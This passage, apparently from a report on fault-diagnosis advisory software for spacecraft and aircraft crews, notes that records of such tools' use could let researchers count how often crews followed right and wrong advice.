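| NEC software, Orion | Unusual relationships between sensors | Which sensors no longer matched | None found |

The people who used these tools could nearly always ask mission control or check a document themselves, so a wrong answer would usually have done little harm. Even complete records of their use would therefore show only part of how a crew behaves when an adviser is its only source of help. The records would still be useful. If they logged what the software recommended, whether anyone opened the explanation, what the crew did and what the fault turned out to be, researchers could count how often crews followed right and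 wrong advice, which they could not do from the F-16 interviews.
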